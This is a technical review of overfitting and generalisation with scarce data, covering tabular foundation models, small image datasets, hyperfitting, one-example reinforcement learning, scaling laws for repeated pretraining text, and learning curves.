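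A random forest beat the network on 72 of the 116 tables, although the abstract describes the networks' accuracy as superior. The forest's average lead over all 116 tables was 2.4 percentage points, which dropout reduced to 1.5. The gap tended to be smallest on tables with a low Bayes risk, which suggests that fitted noise caused much of it. The experiment still showed that a large network can fit a small, noisy table exactly without its predictions collapsing.

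Wyner and colleagues explained the networks' resilience by comparing them to forests. They trained a network on 400 points with noisy labels and split its last layer into eight overlapping sub-networks, each of which still fitted every training label. The sub-networks scored between 79% and 82% on new points, while the whole network scored 85%, because the sub-networks made partly different mistakes. (Wyner and colleagues put the lowest possible error at about 10%, but their labelling rule implies about 14%, so the excess risk was somewhere between one and five points.)

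Averaging cannot remove a chance pattern that all the sub-networks learned, as in any ensemble trained on one sample. One published review of *Modern Neural Networks Generalize on Small Data Sets* (2018) also objected that requiring the network and every sub-network to fit the training data perfectly would work very badly on some datasets.

Since then, pretraining has changed how networks perform on small tables. TabPFN, a series of models now developed by the company Prior Labs, learns from a huge number of artificial tables before it receives any real one. To use it, a developer gives it the whole training table together with the new rows, and it predicts the missing labels without changing its weights. According to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026), the first version could handle 1,000 rows, and the second was the first model of its kind to beat tuned boosted trees on standard benchmarks.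 (Boosted trees are decision trees trained in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.)

The last step of TabPFN-3 is a weighted vote among the training labels. If three training rows have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and labels A, B and A, the model gives A a probability of 0.7. Nearest-neighbour prediction works similarly, but TabPFN learned from the artificial tables how to judge which rows are similar. It therefore has far less to learn from the real table than a network trained from scratch, which reduces sampling variance but introduces bias on tables that differ from the artificial ones.

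Comparisons from 2026 mostly favour the pretrained models on small tables. Prior Labs report that TabPFN-3 beat tuned boosted trees in 80% of comparisons on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 tables. It also did well on six tables, mostly from biomedicine, that had only 102 to 322 examples but 1,117 to 22,215 features, which creates a serious risk that some features match the labels by chance. Each copy of the model uses at most 200 features by default, and averaging more copies with different selections of features improved the results substantially.

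*Beyond IID* (2026) compared 11 models on 142 tables. Pretrained models did best on tables with 100 to 10,000 training rows. Across all the tables, they were clearly ahead on half and level with the best alternative on another fifth. Some of its authors also develop TabPFN, but the study also found that tuned models trained from scratch did better on tables with more than 100,000 rows and on grouped data, where the test rows come from a source that is absent from training, such as a new hospital. In Prior Labs' own tests, TabPFN-3 was ahead on very large tables, so it is unclear which approach is better there, though this matters little for small datasets.

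Two studies, one on loan defaults and one on medical data, found that the pretrained model TabPFN-3 compared better with boosted trees on smaller datasets. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) found it ahead of CatBoost, a boosted-tree method, on 13 of 14 loan-default datasets, with a relative advantage that tended to shrink as the datasets grew. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), TabPFN-3 scored 0.842 on a diabetes dataset and XGBoost, another boosted-tree method, scored 0.828, but the uncertainty on each score was more than 0.02. On two larger intensive-care datasets, XGBoost scored about 0.03 higher than TabPFN-3, a difference well beyond the uncertainty. A pretrained model is therefore a sensible default for a small table, but one small clinical dataset will seldom show that it is better.

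### Small image datasets

Overfitting is a worse problem on small image datasets, because a photograph has thousands of pixels that could match the labels by chance. Tuning a standard network helps more than many methods designed for small datasets. In 2021, Lorenzo Brigato and colleagues published *Tune It or Don't Use It*, which compared eight such methods with a standard network on six small image datasets, including medical and satellite pictures. They tuned all of them equally carefully. With its learning rate, weight decay and batch size chosen on validation data, the standard network beat seven of the methods and was competitive with the eighth. Earlier papers had often compared a tuned new method with an untuned standard network, so some of the progress they reported came from tuning.

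Adding altered copies of the training images directly reduces sampling variance, by an amount that can be calculated for linear regression. Suppose that 100 equally strong features form 50 left-right pairs, and that swapping left and right does not change the label. If a mirrored copy of every example is added, least squares gives both features in a pair the same weight, leaving only 50 weights to estimate. With 200 original examples, the earlier least-squares formula gives a variance of σ² without the copies and 0.33σ² with them. Labelling another 200 real examples instead would have reduced the variance by the same amount.

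Altered copies help only if the alteration leaves the label unchanged. Mirroring a chest X-ray moves the heart to the other side, so training on mirrored copies would teach a network to ignore a rare condition in which the heart is actually on that side. In the linear example, mirroring would bias the predictions by removing any signal that depends on the side.

In the ImageNet experiments of Zhang and colleagues, training on altered copies of the images helped much more than weight decay. Both methods limit what a network can learn from coincidences. Weight decay does this only by keeping weights small, whatever the data, but the copies also add information specific to photographs.

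The benefit of pretraining depends on how similar the old and new images are. Pretraining on ImageNet's everyday photographs teaches a network about edges and textures, but not what a diseased retina looks like. In *Transfusion*, a 2019 study of medical images, Maithra Raghu and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet barely improved accuracy when the medical dataset was large, and that much smaller networks performed about as well as standard ones. With only 5,000 training images, pretraining helped more, mainly in the larger networks.

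None of these remedies deals with cues specific to the place where the images were taken. John Zech and colleagues documented such a case in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018). They trained a network on X-rays from two American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34% of the images from one system and about 1% of those from the other. On new images from the same two systems, the network scored a randomly chosen pneumonia case higher than a randomly chosen healthy one 93% of the time. On images from a third hospital system, it did so 82% of the time.

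A network could also identify which hospital system an image came from, with over 99.9% accuracy. Ranking the images only by the pneumonia rate of their hospital system would have placed an image with pneumonia above one without it 86% of the time. Training on these images therefore strongly favoured learning to recognise the hospital system as well as the disease.

The training set contained well over 100,000 images, but they came from only two hospital systems. For traits that vary between hospitals but not between patients at the same hospital, such as scanner type or film markers, the effective sample size is the number of hospitals. Suppose three hospitals have many sick patients and three have few, and the hospitals differ at random on 1,000 irrelevant yes-or-no traits. Each trait has a 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 1/32 chance of perfectly separating the two groups, so about 31 traits will do so, however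 many patients each hospital has. With 20 hospitals, ten in each group, the expected number is about 0.002.

Shortcuts of this kind are hard to detect by retraining. New patients from the same six hospitals would show the same 31 traits, and networks with different random seeds could all learn the same ones. The measured variance would be low, but the predictions would still fail at other hospitals. Adding hospitals helps, as does choosing images so that the disease is equally common at each site. For the same reason, *Beyond IID* puts all rows from one source in either the training data or the test data. On two of its grouped tables, a random split greatly changed the ranking of the models.

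### What pretraining and partial updates change

Fine-tuning continues training a pretrained model on a new dataset. A vast number of solutions would fit the new labels, but gradient descent tends to find one near the starting weights, so those weights largely determine which solution it finds.

In the earlier regression with 100 examples and 1,000 equally strong features, gradient descent from zero weights missed 90% of the signal, and the excess risk was 4.6σ² for a signal of strength 5σ². If it starts from pretrained weights instead, it finds the exact fit closest to them, so it only has to learn the difference between the pretrained and the true weights. If that difference has a strength of 0.5σ², the excess risk falls to 0.9 × 0.5σ² + 0.11σ² = 0.56σ². The variance due to label noise is still 0.11σ², so the whole improvement comes from reducing the missed signal, which counts as bias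 when the training inputs are fixed.

A deep network also gains from pretraining because it makes the features of examples with the same label more similar. In the linearised model, the correct labels then lie in directions with large eigenvalues, which the network fits before it fits the noise.

Developers often update only part of the model. They may train only the last layers, or use a low-rank update such as LoRA, which freezes each large weight matrix and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights. A rank-8 update to it has 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 weights, about 0.4% as many, and can change the layer's output in only eight directions.

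Updating only some of the weights lowers variance but risks bias, so which weights are updated matters more than how many. In the regression example, updating all 1,000 weights gives an excess risk of 0.56σ². Suppose instead that only ten can change. If all the missing signal belongs to those ten, the excess risk falls to 0.11σ². If none of it does, the excess risk rises to 0.67σ².

A model trained with a low-rank update can still memorise a small dataset. The lowest rate that Tan and colleagues measured for LoRA adapters was 2 bits per trainable weight. At that rate, the 65,536 weights above could store about 131,000 bits, while 1,000 two-class labels contain at most 1,000 bits.

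### Hyperfitting

A fine-tuned language model can become much worse at predicting held-out text while the text it writes gets better. In *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*, Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned language models on only 2,000 passages of 256 tokens for 20 epochs, until the training loss was almost zero. They then had the models continue new texts using greedy decoding, which always chooses the most likely next token. Ordinary models tend to get stuck repeating themselves with this method.

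Human judges compared the continuations with the original human texts. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, they rated the model's version at least as good as the original in 25.6% of cases before hyperfitting and 42.9% afterwards. For TinyLlama, a much weaker model, the figure rose from 4.9% to 34.3%. Copying does not explain the improvement, because fewer than 2% of the generated texts shared more than ten consecutive tokens with the training passages, and blocking longer copied sequences made no noticeable difference to the ratings.

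Meanwhile, the larger model's perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) on the human texts rose from 13 to 103. After hyperfitting, the model's top word had an average probability of 74%, up from 48%, and that probability was just as high when the human writer had chosen another word. Each such mismatch adds a large loss, even if the model's word would have read well. Held-out loss also rose in the deep network of Soudry and colleagues while its error rate fell, but here the measure that improved is human preference.

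Much of the benefit of hyperfitting comes from fixing greedy decoding. The original Llama model scored 38.5% when it chose at random among likely tokens, which is the usual way to avoid loops. Hyperfitting improved on that score by 4.4 points, compared with 17.3 points over the original model's greedy decoding. Whether the hyperfitted model has overfitted depends on its use. It has clearly overfitted as a predictor of human text, so hyperfitting is unsuitable for uses that rely on the model's probabilities.

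Carlsson and colleagues also measured how much the result depends on the order of the training passages. Swapping two passages changed the model's top prediction for about 30% of tokens. Since the data stayed the same, this is large optimisation variance. A model trained on news was rated far higher than one trained on fiction, but this comparison is hard to interpret because they trained only one model on each dataset.

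Li, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Temperature*, reproduced the effect and tested whether hyperfitting only makes a model more confident. Lowering the temperature, which sharpens the probabilities without changing their order, left the share of distinct tokens in the generated text at 0.40, compared with 0.68 after hyperfitting. The lack of change was almost certain, because greedy decoding uses only the top-ranked token, which is the same at any temperature.

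Their evidence about the rankings is stronger. The hyperfitted model picked the original's top-ranked token only about 60% of the time, and 13% of its picks came from outside the original's top ten. Giving the same tokens a fixed bonus in every context did not reproduce the effect, so the new rankings depend on the context. Li and colleagues then obtained similar results with a low-rank update to the last five layers alone. This fits the idea that the model could already write varied text and needed only a change in how it selects words. However, they mainly measured variety, and text with a high share of distinct tokens is not necessarily well written.

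### Reinforcement learning from one example

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on a single maths problem, the most extreme case of a small dataset. At each step, the model wrote 1,024 solutions and a program checked only their final answers. Each update made solutions with above-average rewards more likely.

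Training on one problem raised the model's accuracy on MATH500, a test of 500 problems, from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as training on 1,209 problems. The model solved its training problem almost every time within 100 steps, but its test accuracy kept rising for more than 1,000 steps. Late in training, it had clearly overfitted the training problem, and its solutions to that problem became a multilingual jumble around a correct calculation. The overfitting did little other harm, and the model's solutions to test problems stayed readable.

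One problem can have this effect because it is used mainly to check text that the model itself generates. The problem was easy, and before training, the model already reached the last step in most attempts. The updates therefore reinforced patterns the model already had, many of which are useful for other problems.

Most importantly, the model learned to put its final answer where the checking program could find it. Before training, it did so on only about 60% of the test problems. When Wang and colleagues rewarded any readable answer, right or wrong, accuracy on MATH500 reached 65.4%, compared with 72.8% in the matching run that rewarded only correct answers. Formatting could therefore account for about 29 of the 37 points gained in the matching run. Wang and colleagues also used the test results to choose which stage of training to report, which inflates all the scores somewhat.

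In their small study of fitted noise, a wrong label did more harm when the model could fit it. The best MATH500 score was 74.8% with the right answer, 12.8. It was 64.4% with 929725, a wrong answer that the model never produced and so was never rewarded for, and 57.0% with 4, a wrong answer that the model sometimes gave and could learn to repeat.

Later work found that the method depends heavily on the base model. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained two models on either one selected problem or a full dataset. The table shows the models' accuracy in per cent.

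| Test | Model | Before training | One example | Full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Qwen2.5-7B | 40.8 | 65.2 | 71.0 |
| MATH500 | Llama-3.1-8B | 32.5 | 30.3 | 38.6 |
| Unfamiliar operations | Qwen2.5-7B | 27.2 | 69.2 | 82.4 |
| Unfamiliar operations | Llama-3.1-8B | 60.4 | 69.2 | 76.0 |
| Logic puzzles | Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5 | 0.8 | 42.6 |
| Logic puzzles | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 21.0 |

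One example helped only where the model could already find a correct answer within several attempts. On the logic puzzles, both models were almost always wrong, and only a full dataset helped. In bias-variance terms, the untrained models had a large bias in every case. A single example can remove a bias caused by a fault common to all tasks, such as poor formatting, but not one caused by a missing skill. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that one specially designed problem improved results in physics, chemistry and biology more than larger datasets did. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that models lacking the underlying skills will not see the same benefit.

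A competing explanation is that the Qwen models had already seen the test problems. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) both use this to explain why Qwen models improve even with random or incorrect rewards. In support of this explanation, Qwen2.5-7B, given the first 60% of a MATH500 problem, completed the rest word for word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for Llama-3.1-8B. But Wu and colleagues found no such copying on the unfamiliar operations, where a single example, and even random rewards, also raised Qwen's accuracy. Earlier exposure may inflate the MATH500 results, but it cannot fully explain Qwen's gains.

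*What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) compared 18 training runs on two base models, including three of Wang and colleagues' runs on one or a few examples. Runs that started from the same model tended to improve performance on the same hard problems, even when they came from different groups and used different data and methods. A problem's topic and its similarity to the training data had little to do with whether performance on it improved. The improvements on the two base models had a correlation of only 0.25. This supports the view that such training mostly brings out what a particular model can almost do already.

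Single runs still varied a lot. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the pattern shared by all runs explained 36% of the differences in improvement between problems, and measurement noise explained 7%. The other 57% was specific to the run and came from a mixture of its data, method and random seed. Duan found that the gains of one earlier run predicted those of a new run better than any measure taken from the untrained model, but the correlation was only 0.34.

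## What happens when a language model reads the same text many times?

A language model can usually read its training text two to four times and learn almost as much as it would from new text. Each further pass helps less, and eventually the loss on held-out text rises. In recent experiments with standard settings, this rise mostly began after 4 to 21 passes, and it began sooner for larger models trained on the same text. Strong weight decay, ensembles and random changes to the text all lower the best loss a model can reach.

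### Why a huge collection of text can be too small

Most language models are autoregressive: they predict each token from the tokens before it. They learn to do this from general text during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. The loss is the average cross-entropy per token, measured in nats. According to the Chinchilla law, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, training on about 20 tokens per parameter should give the lowest loss for a given amount of compute.

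By that rule, a model with 100 billion parameters needs two trillion tokens, and few languages or specialist subjects have that much text. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, estimated that one large web collection contains on the order of 100 million usable tokens of Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian. A single pass over that much text suits a model with about 7 million parameters. English text may run short too. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, report that pretraining compute grows fourfold each year, while web text grows by only 3%.

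A model with 300 million parameters could in principle memorise most of a training set of 200 million tokens. Morris and colleagues measured a capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter, which would give this model room for about 1.1 billion bits. If its general knowledge of language gives a loss of 3.75 nats per token, it needs another 5.4 bits to specify each token, or about 1.1 billion bits for the whole training set.

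### The first formula for repeated text

The Chinchilla law estimates the final held-out loss of a model with N parameters that reads D tokens:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is an estimate of the Bayes risk. Researchers fit it and the other constants to the results of many training runs. The law assumes that every token is new.

Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters and for up to 1,500 epochs, to find out what happens when tokens repeat. They replaced D with a smaller, effective amount of data:

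D′ = U + U·R*(1 − e^(−R/R*)).

Here U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of extra epochs after the first, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15. Four epochs count as 3.7 epochs of new text, and 16 epochs count as 10.5. The total never exceeds 16, however long training continues. The formula worked well for moderate repetition. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that read 44 billion tokens four times had a final loss only 0.5% higher than one that read 178 billion tokens once.

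But D′ can only level off, not fall, so the formula cannot represent a rising loss. Muennighoff and colleagues acknowledged this. Their formula badly underestimated the final loss of some runs, such as those with 44 epochs, and Kim and colleagues point out that Muennighoff's team excluded most of the overfitted runs when fitting it.

In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) trained models for up to 16 epochs and compared them with models that had read the same text once. About a quarter of the repeated runs ended with a higher loss than the single pass. The formula doesn't allow for this, because D′ is never smaller than U.

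### Adding a penalty for repetition

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, kept the Chinchilla law and added a cost:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P·R·N/U.

The third term treats repeated tokens as if they were new. The last term penalises repetition and grows with the number of extra epochs and the number of parameters per unique token. P is a fitted coefficient. With this penalty, the predicted loss can fall at first and then rise, as the loss does in practice.

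Lovelace and colleagues fitted the formula to models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens for up to 16 epochs. It explained 95% of the variation in loss among the runs with repeated text, compared with 58% for the effective-data formula. They also tried two more flexible penalties:

- P·R·(N/U)^κ, with one extra exponent
- P·R^δ·(N/U^γ)^κ, with three

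The second formula explained 99% of the variation. With its fitted exponents, doubling the number of extra epochs multiplies the penalty by about 3.2, and doubling the number of parameters multiplies it by about 2.5. Doubling the amount of unique text cuts the penalty by about 45%.

They then trained the model that each law identified as best for 250 million unique tokens and a fixed amount of compute.

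| Law used to choose the model | Parameters | Epochs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, counting repeated tokens as new | 280 million | 12 | 25.31 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 500 million | 7 | 23.91 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 700 million | 5 | 22.90 |

With the fitted constants, the expected loss without a penalty is 2.91 nats for the smallest model and 2.96 for the largest. The penalty reverses this order by adding 0.28 for the smallest, which repeats the text most, and 0.17 for the largest. The totals of 3.19 and 3.14 are close to the measured losses of 3.23 and 3.13. The simplest penalty, P·R·N/U, describes the overall pattern well, but it would have slightly favoured the smallest model because it makes the twelfth epoch no more harmful than the second.

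Extra compute can make results worse if the model is poorly chosen. With 500 million unique tokens, doubling the compute raised perplexity from 18.95 to 20.44 for the model chosen using the Chinchilla law, but lowered it from 18.48 to 17.73 for the model chosen using the law with the penalty.

Muennighoff and colleagues had advised the opposite, putting extra compute into more epochs rather than more parameters. Lovelace and colleagues traced this advice to the constants in the underlying Chinchilla law, which came from another group's experiments and explained only 71% of the variation in the single-epoch runs. With constants fitted to those runs, the law explained 99%, and the effective-data formula also favoured larger models and fewer epochs.

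### How many epochs are too many?

Chai and Xiong checked the penalty with a different optimiser and text collection. They found that the extra loss from training on repeated text, compared with the same amount of new text, was almost proportional to R·N/U. This quantity stays the same if the model and the unique text both double in size, which explains why earlier studies disagreed about whether large models tolerate repetition less well. On a fixed amount of text, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion, but it hardly changed when the amount of unique text grew with the model.

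They also measured how much new text would have produced the same improvement as the repeated text. Each token in the second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 new tokens. The average value of all repeated tokens fell to half a new token after about five epochs for models that read 20 tokens per parameter in total, and after about ten for models that read 300.

The order of the repetitions matters as well as their number. Training a model on each portion of the text several times in a row before moving to the next raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, compared with going through the whole collection repeatedly.

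The two groups disagree about how large a model can usefully be. For 500 million unique tokens, Chai and Xiong estimate from their fit that loss is lowest at 164 million parameters and about five epochs, and that more compute beyond that point raises it. Lovelace and colleagues were still getting better results at 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs. The disagreement may be partly because the penalty was larger in Chai and Xiong's experiments. Their coefficient converts to roughly 0.06 nats per token, assuming 4.4 bytes per token, while Lovelace and colleagues found 0.023. The coefficient therefore seems to depend on the training recipe, so a developer can't simply take it from another group's paper.

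### Much stronger weight decay

Kim and colleagues asked how low the loss can go on a fixed dataset if compute is unlimited. They trained every model on the same 200 million tokens of web text. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, a model with 300 million parameters began to overfit after enough epochs. Adding parameters did not solve the problem, since a model with 1.4 billion parameters had a higher loss than one with 600 million, even when each was trained for the number of epochs that suited it best.

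The best weight decay was 0.8 for their smallest model and 3.2, about 30 times the usual value, for the two largest. When weight decay, learning rate and number of epochs were tuned together, the loss fell steadily as models grew. This agrees with Hastie and colleagues' finding that the right amount of weight decay removes the peak in test error in linear regression.

The usual weight decay of 0.1 has a weak effect at the settings Lovelace and colleagues used. Their model with 700 million parameters took about 19,000 updates to read 250 million tokens five times. Their settings imply that a weight that received no gradient would keep about 81% of its size to the end of training under a weight decay of 0.1, but only 12% under a weight decay of 1.0. Only the stronger setting does much to favour patterns that many passages share, which is the benefit Chatterjee and Zielinski attributed to weight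 decay.

Lovelace and colleagues found that raising weight decay from the usual 0.1 to 1.0 cut the coefficient P by about 70%. It also made models worse when they were trained on the text only once, so the benefit depends on how often the text is repeated. With 250 million unique tokens and a small compute budget, the two settings performed about equally well. With about three times as much compute, perplexity was 20.34 at 1.0 and 23.13 at 0.1.

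### How low can the loss go?

Kim and colleagues tuned weight decay, fitted a curve to the losses of four model sizes, and extended it to estimate the loss of an infinitely large model. They did the same for ensembles, which averaged the logits (the scores before conversion into probabilities) of models that differed only in their random seed.

| Method, with 200 million unique tokens | Loss |
|---|---|
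| Best single model without stronger weight decay | 3.75 |
| One ever-larger model, tuned weight decay | 3.43 |
| Ever more models of 300 million parameters | 3.34 |
| The same, with members tuned for the ensemble | 3.27 |
| Ever more, ever-larger models | 3.17 |

All but the first figure are extrapolations, but the main finding does not depend on them, because an ensemble of just three models with 300 million parameters each had a loss below 3.43. Averaging several smaller models can therefore be better than training one very large one.

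The models that worked best in a large ensemble trained for more epochs and with less weight decay than the models that worked best alone, so each one overfitted more. Averaging removed enough of the resulting variance to make this worthwhile.

Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute, but a single model can keep most of the ensemble's advantage. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight models generate new text, then trained one model with 300 million parameters on a mixture of the generated and original text. Its loss was 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best model of that size trained only on the original. They estimate that without stronger weight decay or ensembles, a model would need 5.17 times as much text to reach the lowest limit in the table, and 3.75 times as much to match their best actual ensemble, which had five models with 1.4 billion parameters each.

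Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, studied how the best achievable loss depends on the size of the model and the amount of unique text. They trained five model sizes on 100 to 400 million tokens, tuning weight decay, learning rate and epochs each time. Extra text helped large models more than small ones. The Chinchilla law can't represent this, because its separate terms for parameters and data make the benefit of extra text the same at every size. They propose

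L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ),

in which the scarcer of the two, parameters or text, has the greater influence on the loss. When they fitted both laws to the results for up to 300 million tokens, the typical error in predicting the losses at 400 million was 0.006 for the new formula and 0.031 for the Chinchilla law. The formula leaves out the number of epochs, so it is useful for estimating what more text would be worth but not for deciding when to stop.

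### What an ensemble removes

In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026) examined why ensembles help so much with repeated text. They trained a model with 85 million parameters on 10 million to 100 million tokens. Held-out loss was lowest after about 9 to 14 epochs and then rose, while training loss kept falling. On 100 million tokens, the best number of epochs fell from 21 to 6 as they increased the model's size from 11 million to 680 million parameters.

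The best number of epochs fell slightly as the amount of text grew, although a penalty proportional to R·N/U would make it rise. The small datasets may have needed more epochs to get started, since one epoch on 10 million tokens was only about 76 updates.

An ensemble that averaged four of the 85-million-parameter models had a loss 0.16 nats lower than a single model twice as wide, which has four times as many parameters as each of them. This corresponds to about 15% lower perplexity for the same training budget. None of these models used weight decay, which put the wide model at a disadvantage, since Kim and colleagues found that larger models need more of it. The size of the ensemble's advantage may therefore not carry over to well-tuned models, though they also found an advantage for ensembles after tuning.

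To explain the effect, Yang and colleagues split the expected squared error of an ensemble of M models into

C_cross + (C_self − C_cross)/M.

C_self is the expected squared error of one model, and C_cross is the expected product of two models' errors on the same input. The formula is the earlier one for an ensemble's variance, with the squared bias added. C_cross is the error the models share (squared bias plus sampling variance), and C_self − C_cross is the variance between models, which averaging reduces.

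Suppose further training reduces the shared error from 0.30 to 0.27 but increases the variance between models from 0.10 to 0.40. A single model's error rises from 0.40 to 0.67, so training should have stopped earlier. For an ensemble of 20 models, the error falls from 0.305 to 0.29, so the extra training was worthwhile.

Yang and colleagues analysed a simplified linear model with as many parameters as examples and no label noise. They proved that, late in training, the variance between models grows with the square root of the training time, while the error the models share stays bounded. Their language models behaved similarly. The part of the loss that averaging the models could remove grew about tenfold by epoch 40, and in fitted curves the best stopping point for an ensemble of four came about 45% later than for one model. But the proof relies on the linear model being exactly at the interpolation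 threshold, where variance is unusually large, so it agrees with the language model results only qualitatively.

### Do diffusion language models resist repetition better?

Training a diffusion language model involves replacing a random share of the tokens in each passage, from almost none to all, with a mask symbol. The model learns to predict the missing tokens from the text on both sides. The masked tokens change every epoch, so the model seldom faces exactly the same task twice. To generate text, it starts from a fully masked passage and fills it in over several steps.

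*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reported that diffusion models achieve a lower held-out loss than autoregressive ones when text is scarce and compute is plentiful. Later experiments confirmed the result but suggest that the autoregressive models did worse mostly because they were weakly regularised.

Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, trained models with 0.6 billion parameters for 120 epochs on 3 billion tokens. An ordinary autoregressive model began to overfit, while a diffusion model kept improving. An autoregressive model trained on randomly masked input had almost the same held-out loss as the diffusion model, so the benefit came from the masking and not from predicting missing tokens in any order.

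Weight decay and dropout are simpler than switching to a diffusion model, and they improved accuracy more. Average accuracy on six language tests was 46.8% for the ordinary autoregressive model, 48.1% for the diffusion model, 50.0% for an autoregressive model with a weight decay of 0.5, and 51.3% for one with 10% dropout in some layers.

Xu and colleagues compared the two kinds of model under both usual and strong weight decay, using 100 million tokens. The table gives the held-out losses.

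| Parameters | Autoregressive, usual | Diffusion, usual | Autoregressive, strong | Diffusion, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 million | 3.95 | 3.65 | 3.47 | 3.58 |
| 257 million | 3.88 | 3.60 | 3.42 | 3.48 |
| 664 million | 3.82 | 3.68 | 3.37 | 3.39 |

Diffusion models had a lower loss by 0.14 to 0.30 with the usual weight decay, but autoregressive models had a lower loss by 0.02 to 0.11 when weight decay was strong. The second gap is too small to establish a winner, because a diffusion model's reported loss is an upper limit on its true loss. The autoregressive models also had an advantage in tuning, because Xu and colleagues chose those models' learning rate and number of epochs together with the weight decay, whereas the diffusion models received the same weight decay without further tuning.

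The diffusion models needed far more computation. The protocol allowed the diffusion model with 257 million parameters to train for up to 500 epochs, while the best autoregressive model of that size trained for 16. Scarce text alone is a weak reason to choose a diffusion model, though one may be preferable for other reasons.

### Changing the text on every pass

Developers can get some of the benefit of masking by altering the training text of an ordinary autoregressive model, much as they crop or recolour photographs. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested several such alterations on a 150-million-parameter model with only 75 million tokens of training text. They always measured the loss on unaltered text.

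| Change during training | Lowest held-out loss | Epoch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.015 | 16 |
| Mask 15% of tokens | 3.910 | 28 |
| Replace 15% of tokens with random ones | 3.841 | 28 |
| Reverse half of the passages | 3.910 | 32 |
| Sometimes predict a token up to five places ahead | 3.870 | 60 |
| Move the middle of half the passages to the end | 3.947 | 16 |
| Replace 5%, reverse half and predict further ahead | 3.805 | 68 |

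Random replacement worked better than masking. Chen and colleagues offer two explanations. The more convincing one is that the mask symbol never appears in ordinary text, so a model that trains with it has to adjust when the symbol disappears. They also suggest that a wrong but plausible token is harder to deal with than an obvious gap, which is doubtful because a token drawn at random from the whole vocabulary will seldom be plausible.

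They conclude that moving the middle of a passage to the end has essentially no benefit. It lowered the best loss by 0.07 but did not delay overfitting, and by epoch 40 the loss was higher than with unchanged text.

Combining methods can also make results worse. Replacing 15% of tokens while predicting further ahead gave a loss of 3.995, barely better than using neither method, because the replacements removed much of the nearby context that the harder predictions depend on. Lowering the learning rate at the end of training reduced the loss to 3.909, which was still worse than either method alone.

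The largest uncertainty is how much of the benefit of masking would remain with strong weight decay. Chen and colleagues used a weight decay of only 0.033, a third of the usual value. Xu and colleagues started from well-tuned models with strong weight decay and added a second training loss on randomly masked copies of the text. In one matched pair of runs with 140 million parameters, this lowered the held-out loss by 0.003, compared with 0.105 from masking in Chen and colleagues' models of similar size. The benefit was larger in bigger models, reaching about 0.03 at 1.4 billion parameters. Xu and colleagues estimate that, for very large models trained on 200 to 400 million tokens, the masked copies help about as much as 1.3 times as much unique text would.

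## What can held-out tests show when data are few?

With 100 held-out examples, a developer can usually tell whether a network has learned anything, but not which of two good networks is better. If the developer picks the best of many scores, that score partly reflects luck, and leaks between training and test data can make a useless network look accurate. Large public test sets have remained mostly reliable after years of reuse, but small test sets are less robust to it.

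### Reading learning curves

A learning curve plots error against training time or the number of training examples. In a plot against training time, high training and held-out errors that stay close together suggest bias, too little training or very noisy labels. Near-zero training error with much higher held-out error suggests variance or fitted noise. If held-out error falls and then rises, the network has probably begun to fit noise in a way that worsens its predictions on new examples, though the error may fall again later.

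Plotting training error and error on new inputs against dataset size separates these causes better. For least squares with ten features, a model of the right form and label noise of variance s, the earlier formulas give a training error of about 0.5s with 20 examples, 0.9s with 100 and 0.99s with 1,000. The error on new inputs is about 2s, 1.11s and 1.01s. Variance causes the gap, which closes as both curves approach the Bayes risk s. If the model has the wrong form, the curves meet at a higher level that includes the squared bias.

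If the gap between training and held-out error is still closing as examples are added, more examples would help. Once the two error curves have met, more examples are of little use. A more flexible model will then lower the remaining error if it comes from bias, but not if it comes from noise.

A network that fits every label has zero training error at every dataset size, so only its held-out error can show whether more data helps. If held-out error stops falling as training examples are added, the developer can retrain with early stopping or stronger weight decay. If the error then levels off at a lower value, that would suggest that fitting noise caused part of the original error.

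Learning curves are not always smooth. Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025), in *LCDB 1.1*, measured curves on 265 tabular datasets, with each training set about 9% larger than the last. About 14% of the curves were significantly ill-behaved, meaning that error rose at some point or the gains from more data did not steadily diminish. The figure was 27.9% for plain neural networks. Some curves had a peak, as in double descent, and others got worse with more data and never recovered. An earlier version of the database used steps of about 41%, which can hide a narrow peak. It is therefore risky to predict the benefit of more data by extrapolating from a few points.

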